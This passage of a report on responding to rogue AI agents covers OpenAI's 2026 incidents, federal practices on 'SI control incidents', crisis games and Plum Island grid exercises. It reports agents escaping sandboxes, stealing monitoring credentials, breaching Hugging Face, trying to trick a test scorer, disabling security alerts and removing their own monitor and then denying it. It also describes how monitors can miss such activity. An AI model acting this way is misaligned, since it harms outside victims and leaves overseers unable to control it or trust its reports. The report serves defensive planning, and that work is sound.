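exposure = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt

The table compares the two incidents. The times for July come from OpenAI, and the times for September come from Teknófilo's *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno*.

| | July | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| First outside contact to the alert that led to a stop | About 11.5 days | 12 minutes |
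| That alert to the stop | 5 hours 34 minutes, when staff began stopping runs | 2 hours 32 minutes |

In July, the delay was mainly in detection. An instant halt at the 19 July alert would have shortened the exposure by only 2 per cent and would not have helped Hugging Face, which had cut the agents off six days earlier. In September, the alert came quickly, and the delay was in deciding to halt and then halting. If the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately used a 35-second halt, the exposure would have lasted less than 16 minutes instead of 2 hours and 44 minutes.

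The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order to stop. In September, staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped, and stopping runs faster does not resolve that confusion. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports one case in which OpenAI no longer needs anyone to decide, because a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that it has reached the internet. This still depends on the monitor detecting the contact, and in September it missed the importance of some other signs because it classed the attempts as failed.

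OpenAI also ran its recordings of the July activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI's engineers already knew what had happened in July when they built the system. An alert would also have helped little if staff had again let the run continue, as they did on 27 June. The rule to pause unless staff can rule out a real problem may therefore matter as much as the better monitor.

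### "Super intelligence" and uninstructed actions

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued their ten practices for incidents that arise while organisations train or test "super intelligence". This is the agencies' term for artificial intelligence, not for machines cleverer than people. ExecutiveGov explains that an executive order tells US agencies to use it, or the abbreviation SI, in official communications. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but can also apply to those that deploy them.

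The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, and are meant to limit the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but posed a foreseeable risk of one.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. Suppose a water utility lets an agent read the water level in a tower but forbids it to control the pumps. If the agent starts a pump on its own, that is a control incident. If it starts the pump because an intruder hid an instruction in a maintenance file, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and the utility has an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

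The National Law Review distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, in which the AI system is the target, from control incidents, in which it is the source of the trouble. The distinction is useful because the repairs differ. After an attack, the utility has to remove the intruder and close the way in. After a control incident, it has to find out why the agent exceeded its task and whether other copies of the model would do the same. The two can overlap, since an agent that acts without instructions may attack somebody else's computers, as happened in July.

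The operator watching the pump takes the same first steps in either case. The exclusion also leaves out much of what infrastructure operators currently face, such as the attackers who used AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers in August, though other guidance covers such attacks.

### The ten practices

The first two practices concern preparation. The agencies advise organisations to give an agent access only to what its task requires, use computers that they can discard after one run, and route any network access through a monitored gateway to approved addresses. Organisations should watch especially for ways an agent could copy its own weights or run a model without monitoring, and should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in these controls. Senior leaders should accept the risk before a run starts. The agencies also recommend drills, outside auditors and a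 scale for rating the severity of incidents. Such a scale might have helped the staff on call on 27 June, who had to judge an unfamiliar event for themselves.

For detection, the third practice is to define what each agent may do and to monitor the model, the software it acts through, the computer and the network. Organisations can place decoys where only an agent exceeding its limits would touch them. The fourth practice is to protect and test the monitors themselves. Agents should have no access to the monitors or logs, and the monitors should treat a model's output as a possible attack on them. In July the agents stole monitoring credentials, which shows why protecting the monitors needs to be a separate practice.

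The fifth and sixth practices cover the response. Investigators need to keep the model's weights, a record of its attempted actions and logs that nobody can alter. People should verify the main facts, with help from models of a different family. Meanwhile, the organisation should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents, cancel any passwords they obtained and rebuild compromised systems. It should also have a policy for shutting down agents when their monitor fails, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Otherwise, an agent that disabled its monitor could carry on unobserved.

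Under the seventh practice, on recovery, agents stay off until staff verify that the monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. Staff can replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it. OpenAI's experience strongly supports this practice. The company repaired the compromised service after 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet within about a day.

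Recovery is harder if the incident happened during training, because a model can learn from how its trainers respond. If they penalise the model only when a monitor catches it misbehaving, it may learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore recommend repairs that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

The last three practices cover reporting to affected parties, the government and the public. Organisations should also tell those whose systems the agent used only as a route to its target. They should first meet any legal duty to report, and can then voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of the 19 July alert, but other victims have waited much longer. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, OpenAI told Australia about a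 breach of a government website 84 days after it happened.

### What a grid or water operator can use

A utility could adopt most of the practices on preparation and detection with little change, and many of them resemble CISA's advice for control networks. The agencies' definition of a control incident already fits a power station, since their examples include an agent that moves physical equipment without authorisation. A utility would need to adapt the halt the most.

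OpenAI could leave its strongest models idle for 11 days, but half-full water towers in the imagined town of 20,000 would run dry in 4.8 hours without pumping. Shutting down a large power station can cause the shortage its operator is trying to prevent. A utility therefore needs to be able to halt the agent while the plant keeps running under its ordinary controls. The rule against restarting too early should apply only to the agent.

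Halting an agent halfway through a task can also be dangerous. Suppose it has started pumps that fill a town's water tower 200,000 litres an hour faster than the town is using the water, and the tower has room for another 100,000 litres. If the halt stops the agent but leaves the pumps on, the tower overflows after half an hour. The halt should also hand control to local equipment that can stop the pumps when the tower is full. Engineers have to decide in advance what each machine will do when its agent is halted, as they do for a lost control link.

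Equipment can also respond much faster than OpenAI's staff. Under the August rules, up to an hour could pass between a monitor's first alert and a pause. An agent that opened one circuit breaker a minute could open 60 in that time, and the 35-second halt would not close them. A gateway that accepted no more than two switching commands from the agent in any 60 minutes would let it open at most two breakers in that hour. If an emergency required faster switching, staff would have to send the commands themselves.

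Many utilities would rent an AI model that runs on a supplier's computers, so they could not operate a central halt like OpenAI's. They could still cancel the agent's passwords and cut its connection. Disconnecting one computer may not be enough, because an agent can have access to several tools and services, as participants at a NIST workshop noted (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). The utility should know beforehand which accounts the agent uses and be able to cancel all of them at once.

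If the agent belongs to somebody else, the utility is in Hugging Face's position. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI began to stop the tests. An operator should be ready to cut off access without knowing who is behind an attack or waiting for the agent's owner to call.

### Voluntary rules and unclear motives

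The ten practices are voluntary. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators of the July incident, wants enforced rules that apply to everyone. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she called trying only to secure test environments a "losing battle", because agents six months later will be much better at finding gaps. Her argument is persuasive for organisations that keep adopting stronger models. A utility can limit the problem by keeping a simpler model that does its job adequately.

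The practices may still gain some legal force. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

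The TechRadar article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that the guidance neglects victims. Hugging Face was not training or testing an agent when the attack reached it, so it falls outside the guidance's main audience. The article also criticises the agencies for leaving accounts and access tokens off their list of what to monitor. A security vendor benefits from such concerns, but the criticism is reasonable, since a victim usually cannot see the agent's reasoning and must rely on records of account activity.

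It can also be hard to tell why an agent acted. On 3 October, an OpenAI agent told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off alerts to the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied it. OpenAI could not tell whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The federal definition does not require proof of bad intent, but the first agent's action is still hard to classify as instructed or uninstructed.

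Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents in the July attack could already produce the test's answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Early accounts had treated the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The investigators' finding appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the break-in. They spent a total of six days working at OpenAI, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They relied heavily on AI, including an agent that had taken part in the attack, to read the records. Cotra does not believe it deceived them, but they had no way to confirm this.

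OpenAI's report also leaves out the specific prompt that researchers gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Without it, outsiders cannot fully check how far the agents' actions departed from the task.

Responders cannot wait weeks to learn why an agent crossed a limit, so they should halt it whether it misunderstood an order or meant to evade control. The reason matters more when they decide whether to restart it. A clearer instruction may correct a misunderstanding, but a tendency to evade monitoring could be present in every copy of the model.

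## RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise and other crisis games

In spring 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, began testing how the US government might respond to AI agents that attack infrastructure and spread by themselves. Over two months it ran a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, with 50 participants in all. The participants' advice depended heavily on who they thought was behind the attack, and they had no list of the systems they would need to disconnect.

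### The script and the players

The players acted as an imaginary Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group on the US National Security Council that prepares advice for the president. A facilitator played the national security adviser and led the discussion (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). An expert briefed the group at the start of each of two turns and answered questions.

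The first turn was set in late 2025 or early 2026, then the near future. A cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power companies, killing 26 people in Los Angeles and causing disruption across the country. There were reports of similar attacks abroad, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players had to decide whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

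The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they were trying to achieve.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US decision-makers | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
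| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only a third of the players had worked in government, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials. RAND invited people from the defence, foreign affairs, Treasury and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies. Smith and colleagues do not mention anyone from a utility or from the energy or homeland security departments. The players' uncertainty about what they could unplug showed a gap in what national security specialists know, and a grid engineer might have answered some of their questions in minutes.

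### Why the players needed to know who was responsible

Attribution, or working out who is behind an attack, divided the players because each suspect called for a different response and the United States could not carry out all of them at once.

| Suspect | Response the players favoured | What it required of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | China is the opponent |
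| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China should join it |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the spread | China has to cooperate at once |

A government rushing forces towards Taiwan could hardly ask Beijing to help it shut down networks the same day. Choosing the wrong response could also make the right one impossible later, because China would have little reason to trust a country that had just accused it of an act of war.

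Early evidence may not settle who is responsible for an attack. Suppose officials think China is three times as likely as a rogue agent to be responsible. Investigators then find software that a Chinese hacking group has used before. They would expect to find it in 60 per cent of Chinese attacks, but also in 30 per cent of attacks by rogue agents, because an agent can copy methods from published reports. The finding is twice as likely if China is responsible, so the odds double to 6 to 1. If the United States then mobilised against China, there would still be a one in seven chance that it was acting against a country whose help it urgently needed.

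The exercise assumed that identifying the attacker would take a week, which was a reasonable guess. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in a week after the attack ended. But officials have still not said who carried out that month's attacks on Minnesota's water systems. A week is also a long time if the attacker is copying itself. If the number of copies doubled every 12 hours, it would grow more than 16,000-fold in seven days.

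The players also worried about further attacks, and said that not knowing what was coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive steps. This is dangerous because officials would feel the most pressure to act in the first hours, when they knew the least about whom to act against.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players in seven runs of another RAND exercise also struggled to identify who was behind a mixture of protests, online propaganda, hacking and physical attacks in time to respond. The similar results are useful but are not independent evidence, because RAND wrote both scripts and made the culprit hard to identify in each.

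### Actions that help against any attacker

Players in the Robot Insurgency runs looked for what they called no-regret actions, steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They proposed strengthening the cyberdefences of vital infrastructure and military command links, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

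The term "no-regret" understates the harm that isolating data centres can do. Isolation may be the right response whether the attacker is China, terrorists or an AI agent, but it is still harmful if a particular data centre turns out not to be compromised. If officials suspect 20 data centres and only one is compromised, isolating them all would cut off 19 unnecessarily, and some of these may run hospital records or payment systems. Officials therefore also need to know how much damage each disconnection would do and how quickly they could reverse it.

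The other two proposals are limited instead by the time they take. Nobody can quickly strengthen the defences of thousands of water and power companies, and a plan for neutralising robots is useful only if somebody wrote it before the robots became dangerous. Most of what the players wanted to do regardless of the culprit would have to be done in the months before a crisis.

An agency can find more such actions by listing the plausible causes and checking each proposed step against all of them. These causes include an ordinary fault, which the players had less reason to consider after 26 deaths. Sending crews to substations and confirming that the backup radios work make sense whatever the cause, but publicly accusing a foreign government does not.

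### What the players found missing

The players wanted to take vulnerable infrastructure offline before the attackers reached it, but they did not know which systems were most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. That list is too broad for deciding whether to disconnect a particular pumping station or predicting how doing so would affect the town. Building a useful list would require collecting the kind of inventory that CISA asks each utility to make and adding what depends on each system.

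In all four runs, the players doubted that the government could shut down robots, vehicles and control systems on a large scale. They wanted to be able to stop only the riskiest ones. Private companies own most of this equipment, and foreign companies made some of it, so the government would need agreements with them in advance. Some players suggested physical switches, since a machine that attackers control may ignore an order sent to its software. Two of the groups also discussed security and civil rights, because somebody could abuse a switch that lets a government stop millions of machines. The exercise shows that officials would try to order a shutdown without knowing whether they had the means to carry it out.

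The players also wanted a team that could quickly examine a captured AI model, find out who had made it, judge whether the attack was deliberate and suggest countermeasures. They noted that most people with these skills work for AI companies. Such work can also be slow. Outside researchers published their findings about why OpenAI's agents acted as they did more than six weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and a government would have to make its main decisions long before then.

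All four groups recommended steps that would require coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. But participants in only one group pointed out that agents as widespread as those in the second turn would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks. This is easy to overlook in a meeting room where everyone can hear each other. That group asked for a secure channel that would still work, and all four groups wanted backup systems that could take over if the main infrastructure was beyond quick repair.

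The groups agreed less on how to fight the agents or involve the public. Ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics and could wreck the equipment the players were trying to save. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, but others replied that vigilantes could destroy machines the country needed to recover. All four groups did agree that Washington should set up a private channel to Beijing on rogue AI before it needed one.

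### Four exercises with different questions

RAND Europe and two partners used the same two-turn format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each country acting as cabinet ministers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large numbers of cyberattacks. The government had publicly funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own mistake. In the second turn, an open-weight model with similar abilities and few safeguards appeared, and the government lost whatever influence it had gained by putting pressure on one company.

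In these exercises, ministers had to decide when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis. They had no agreed answer and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Participants therefore wanted governments to agree in advance on the thresholds at which an AI incident becomes a national crisis. They also found that national agencies had no basic assessment of which infrastructure was exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. This gap resembles the missing list in the American runs and strengthens that finding, because the officials came from other countries and faced a different attacker.

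The threshold for calling a government's crisis committee should be a measurable number. For example, the committee could meet if three utilities lose control of equipment within 24 hours, whatever the cause. If the threshold is low, ministers will sometimes meet because of a storm, but an unnecessary meeting does little harm.

Inverted Rook, another RAND game, simulates a long emergency. *A New Wargame for a New Kind of Crisis* (2026), by RAND researchers Heather Williams and Ian Mitch, describes its scenario, a war over Taiwan during which banks, ports and the power grid come under attack at home. The players include emergency managers, private infrastructure operators and national security officials. The game tests how national, state and local authorities would share work and supplies when several systems fail at once.

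Williams and Mitch found that American emergency plans mostly assume a short disaster in one region, in which neighbouring states send help. In a longer national crisis, states might keep their crews and generators for themselves. Public messages could also conflict, because national leaders may want to look strong to deter an enemy while local officials want residents to store water. Both problems would also arise if AI agents had caused the crisis, since a mayor would have to find pumps and generators either way.

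On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game in which members of two House committees played the US government during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. The members met in private so that they could speak candidly, but reporters received a summary of the scenario, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026).

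Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI or data, such as logistics software and stolen credentials. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The AI agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. When the members protected the main transport hubs, it added attacks on the software and IT companies that connect shippers with ports. In the third move it attacked undefended AI software that schedules cargo, aiming to corrupt the information behind American decisions.

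CSIS asked how an adaptive opponent would respond to each defensive choice, and found that the opponent moves to whatever the defenders leave exposed. That is plausible, but the rules made it likely. Suppose Washington has 30 tokens and puts three on each target, while Beijing has only 12. If Beijing can see the defence before it moves, it can put six tokens on each of two targets and win both. A real attacker can find many exposed systems by searching the internet, but cannot see every defence. Running the game again with hidden defences would show how much of the result came from letting Beijing see them first.

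CSIS also concludes that the game showed how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing, which one game cannot establish. The agent's moves resembled past Chinese operations, but CSIS had trained it on those operations.

In June 2024, CISA held an exercise on attacks on AI systems. More than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a security incident in a system that used AI, according to CISA. They wanted to find out what companies and agencies would need to tell each other. Participants said that such an incident requires a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

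The follow-up is the most useful part of CISA's example, because a second exercise can show whether people are able to carry out a plan that looked sensible on paper. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records that the agency used the first exercise to help write a playbook for sharing information, then held a second in which AI companies and infrastructure operators tried out a draft.

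### How much these games prove

The Robot Insurgency runs are good evidence that a group of experienced people, given this crisis, would notice certain gaps, but they are little evidence of how a real crisis would end. RAND had written the second turn beforehand, so a group that ordered an excellent shutdown in the first turn would have faced the same worldwide spread of agents a week later as a group that did nothing. Nobody scored the recommendations or worked out their effects.

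For the same reason, one of the gloomiest results deserves little weight. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the rogue agents had spread so far, but that spread was an assumption in the script. The players' reaction is a good argument for acting early, though it isn't evidence that real agents would spread as far.

Some of the agreement between groups may also come from the exercise's design. The players discussed options that their fictional staff had prepared, and the scenario already had the government considering a shutdown of digital systems, so it is less surprising that all four groups wanted better ways to shut things down. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and the mix of players varied greatly, so nobody can tell whether a difference between two groups came from the players or the scenario.

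Four runs is a small sample. If only half of all such groups would raise a particular point, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four groups raised it. RAND also chose many of the players for their interest in AI, so they were not a random sample.

RAND mostly makes modest claims for these exercises. Girven, who describes 52 runs of nine AI crisis scenarios, writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Three decades earlier, in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, Schwabe (1994) warned RAND's readers that gaming is not a way of solving problems and wrote that a good game produces understanding. Girven also calls the runs a growing body of empirical evidence on how people reason about AI policy. That is fair as long as the evidence concerns what people notice and argue about, but more runs of the same kind would not show whether their plans work.

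An article published in 2026 by War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that wargames should become more like experiments, with controlled conditions and many repeated runs. It describes a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. The models avoided war, even after one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons when that side was given an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms. An earlier study had found nuclear use in 95 per cent of its simulations. The article suggests that the design of the game, more than the nature of the models, explains results like this, but acknowledges that a few runs of each version cannot prove it.

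Their experiment is a strong warning for crisis games about AI, because one sentence in the instructions may decide whether players see an imaginary agent as bent on conquest or merely stubborn. They also point out that games encourage players to act more than they would in reality. Players who have set aside time to advise a president are unlikely to recommend waiting.

AI players would make an exercise much cheaper to repeat and allow hundreds of runs in a few hours. But every copy of a model has the same biases, so repeated runs can give a precise but wrong answer. An agency could use AI players to find out which details of a script change the result, and save its human players for the versions that matter. It would still have to test people to find out whether its own duty officer would pick up the phone.

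### A plan for one game

A national agency could run a more informative game in half a day with 12 players and about nine organisers. It should first choose one narrow question that it can answer with a game, such as how long it takes, after the first strange report from a utility, for someone with authority to order a disconnection and for every affected utility to confirm receipt. "Are we ready for rogue AI?" is too vague. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises sponsors to use a game to learn rather than to prove something.

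Players should take the roles they hold in real life. The agency could send its night duty officer, a director and a lawyer. A grid control room could send a supervisor, a water utility two operators, and a telephone company an engineer. The other five could be an energy ministry official, an intelligence analyst, a local emergency manager, a press officer and a security manager from an AI company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, AI companies already work through similar scenarios privately, including power and water failures, so some will have useful experience.

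A crisis game with only national officials would leave out the local emergency managers whom utilities call first. In a 2017 game, private infrastructure companies looked to national agencies for information about threats, but relied on local emergency managers and state resources once there was physical damage or loss of life, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017).

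The players should sit in separate rooms and play in real time, so that a 20-minute delay in the game lasts 20 minutes. The organisers choose the true cause beforehand and keep it secret. An ordinary software fault should be one of the possible causes, and the invitation should not mention robots or AI. Each new piece of information goes only to the players who would receive it in reality.

| Time | New information | Who receives it | What organisers watch for |
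|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Pumps at two stations change speed without an order | Water utility | When the agency hears about it |
| 0:20 | The control room loses contact with 12 substations, but the power stays on | Grid operator | Whether anyone connects the two events |
| 0:45 | Investigators find software that a foreign hacking group has used | Intelligence analyst | Whether the others treat this as proof |
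| 1:15 | Telephones, email and chat stop working | Everyone | Who can still reach whom |
| 1:45 | A customer's AI agent may be sending the commands, but staff cannot confirm it | AI company | Whether the warning gets through |
| 2:15 | One town has four hours of water left | Water utility | Who sends crews, and who may reconnect the pumps |
| 2:45 | Play ends | Everyone | Which utilities never received the order |

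An opposing team of three people should control the attacker and respond to what the players do, choosing from a short list of moves such as forging a status reading, returning to an unrepaired machine, moving to another utility or going quiet. Two umpires, including an engineer who knows the equipment, decide the effects using rules they wrote before the game. For example, if a utility has cut its remote connections, an attack through those connections fails. The players' decisions then affect what happens, unlike in Robot Insurgency.

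If the secret cause is an AI agent, the team could give it a dull goal, such as keeping a pumping schedule on target, and have it treat the operators as an obstacle. The team should avoid playing it as a film villain, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored. An AI model could suggest moves, but the agency should first check how believable they are. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game held for a similar purpose, in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-powered state in an imaginary Arctic crisis.

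At 1:15 the organisers should simulate a communications failure by collecting the players' mobile phones and disconnecting the rooms. The players can then use only backup equipment that their organisations own and that they have brought with them. If the water utility's emergency radio is in a locked cupboard 40 kilometres away, its players have to manage without it. An umpire can carry written messages between rooms with a ten-minute delay. Every message needs an exercise label, and the organisers need their own working line and an agreed phrase for stopping play. NORAD's false alarms showed why these precautions are necessary.

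A note-taker in each room should record each decision, the time, who made it and what information was missing. The agency also needs exact times for key events, including when it first heard of the problem, when somebody ordered the disconnection and when each utility confirmed it. Every half hour, each player should privately write down how likely they think each cause is. Those estimates will show whether the group agreed or just followed the most senior person.

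The agency should then run the game again with new players in the same kinds of job, changing only one thing and keeping the script, the secret cause and the opposing team's instructions the same. For example, it could give the duty officer authority in advance to order the disconnection. RAND similarly concluded from Inverted Rook that settling the federal government's powers beforehand would allow a faster response. Smith and colleagues propose a similar change to Robot Insurgency, in which future players might have a way to identify the attacker quickly.

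One repeat will show little, because the second group would have an even chance of being faster than the first even if the new authority made no difference. A better test would have three groups play each version, assigned at random. If the authority made no difference, all three groups with it would be faster than all three without it only one time in 20. Six half-day games would need 72 players, which a national agency could probably find through its regional offices.

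Within a week, each problem should have one named owner, a deadline and a test that shows whether the repair worked. A task such as "improve communications" is too vague to finish. The table gives three examples of what such a game might produce.

| Problem in the game | Owner | Deadline | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two utilities never received the order | Head of the agency's duty office | 60 days | Reach every utility by radio within 15 minutes, at night and without warning |
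| Nobody knew which connections the water plant could lose | Operations manager at the water utility | 90 days | Run the plant for a day with those connections off |
| The lawyer and the director disagreed about who could give the order | The agency's chief lawyer | 30 days | A duty officer who did not play finds the answer in the written rules within two minutes |

Some problems will need a different kind of study from a game. RAND used a series of games to explore how NATO might defend the Baltic states, and researchers followed up with detailed technical work on particular military capabilities, according to an earlier article in War on the Rocks. If an umpire in the agency's game rules that a crew restarts the pumps in 45 minutes, only a test on real equipment can show whether the crew would actually take three hours.

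## Live attack exercises on real grid equipment: Plum Island and Locked Shields

On Plum Island, off the coast of New York, American utilities practise defending and restarting a small working power grid while a red team attacks it. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia runs a yearly exercise called Locked Shields, which in 2026 included real power-plant controllers. In either exercise, a player's mistake can open a breaker or throttle a generator, and everyone can see it happen.

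### How a black start works

A large power station needs electricity for its own pumps and fans before it can generate any. After a total blackout, operators must therefore do a "black start", in which they rebuild the grid from a small generator that can start by itself. Gary Seifert, an engineer who helped build the Plum Island grid, says in *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) that any generator bigger than 30 or 40 megawatts needs a smaller one to start it.

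1. Crews open the breakers across the dead area, so that customers do not all reconnect at once.
2. They start a small diesel or gas generator, usually from a battery.
3. They connect it to a line and a nearby substation, then add a few customers to give it a steady load.
4. They extend this route, called a cranking path, from substation to substation until it reaches a larger power station, which uses the electricity to start its own machinery.
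5. The larger station takes on more customers, one block at a time.
6. Once two areas are running separately, operators match their voltage, frequency and timing, and close the breaker between them.

The early steps are delicate because one small generator supports everything. Suppose it can supply 2 megawatts and the operator's screen shows a load of 1.2. The operator connects a district that should draw 0.5, expecting a total of 1.7. But if an attacker has altered the reading and the true load is 1.6, the total will be 2.1 megawatts. The generator slows down, its protection disconnects it, and the crew has to start again. The same overload can happen without an attacker, because after a long outage a district's fridges and heaters all switch on together and draw more than usual.

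Joining two areas requires measurements that are both recent and correct. If one area runs at 60 hertz and the other at 60.1, their alignment shifts by 36 degrees every second. A reading that arrives two seconds late is wrong by 72 degrees, and closing the breaker at that angle could damage a generator, as happened in the Aurora test.

Crews also have to talk to each other before they put power on a line, because somebody may be working on it. Their phones and radios may have run out of battery by then.

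### RADICS on Plum Island, 2017–2020

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS) programme to develop tools for a black start during a cyberattack. RADICS assumed that attackers had already got in, whereas most security research tries to keep them out. The aim was to restore power within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider.

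The University of Illinois built the test grid from small substations with the same kinds of equipment that real utilities use. Power lines joined the substations into a cranking path. Plum Island suited the project because the government controls access and DARPA could run part of the island on a separate grid. The animal disease laboratory there kept its own supply.

For the exercise of 1 to 7 November 2018, the organisers imagined that parts of the American grid had been without power for a month and that the backup batteries were flat. The players ran two fictional companies, Utility A and Utility B. Utility B had orders to keep power on at Building 257, a derelict laboratory that stood in for a site vital to national defence. Its crews first restored power to the building by hand because they assumed they could not trust the computers. Operators in western Ukraine had also restored power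 by hand within hours of a real attack in December 2015.

The organisers put three inflatable figures with electric fans above the building. The figures waved as long as the building had power. They were a joke, but also an indicator that no intruder on the network could falsify.

The attacks continued while the crews worked. The red team released a program that destroyed data. Newman (2018) reported that an attack on the last day tripped the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations, and the crews had to begin the black start again. Restoring equipment was slow even between attacks, because a repaired device could be reinfected as soon as a crew connected it to one that was still infected.

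Walter Weiss, who ran RADICS, said that an attacker can make the grid give false information about its state. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) gives the example of a dead substation that appears on a screen to have power. Nobody will try to restore it, and a whole area may stay dark. Several of the tools therefore checked the grid's condition without relying on the control system.

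One of them, GridState, came from a research arm of the American electric cooperatives, which are small customer-owned utilities. When a breaker received a command, GridState checked for voltage on the far side to see whether the breaker had moved, then alerted an operator, who could ask the control room whether anyone had sent the command. If nobody had, a technician drove to the substation and switched the breaker to local control, in which most breakers ignore remote commands. In T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020), the cooperatives' chief scientist, Craig Miller, writes that GridState had given an accurate picture in every exercise so far. Miller's organisation developed the system, and the article gives no error rates.

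Another team built a sensor that picked up the faint radio signals a controller gives off and raised an alarm if they did not match the controller's normal software. In its first exercise, the sensor was too fragile for outdoor use and its alarms were too unreliable to act on. A laboratory demonstration might not have revealed either fault. The team returned several times, and by the final exercise the sensor was warning crews about suspicious controllers.

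The seventh and last exercise took place over five days in October 2020, with three fictional utilities that had to supply power to each other. Utility staff and National Guard members operated the tools for the first time, taking over from the researchers who had made them. Weiss considered this the main change, because research tools often work only when their inventors use them.

DARPA concluded that the tools could catch threats on a grid, but its closing account gives no detection or restoration times, so readers cannot tell how close the crews came to the seven-day aim. The programme also found that grid devices still had no built-in way for investigators to extract evidence after an attack. Utilities that lost their control systems could need weeks to model tens of thousands of points on the grid by hand before restoring it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a prototype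 that produces such models on a laptop in seconds or minutes.

### Liberty Eclipse since 2022

The Department of Energy used the name Liberty Eclipse for a two-day discussion in Rhode Island in December 2016 and for its part in the 2018 exercise. It later took over the Plum Island grid and held its first full-scale exercise there in 2022. Utilities need such a place because few grid operators would allow even a simulated attack on their live systems, as Idaho National Laboratory notes in *Does practice make perfect?* (2024).

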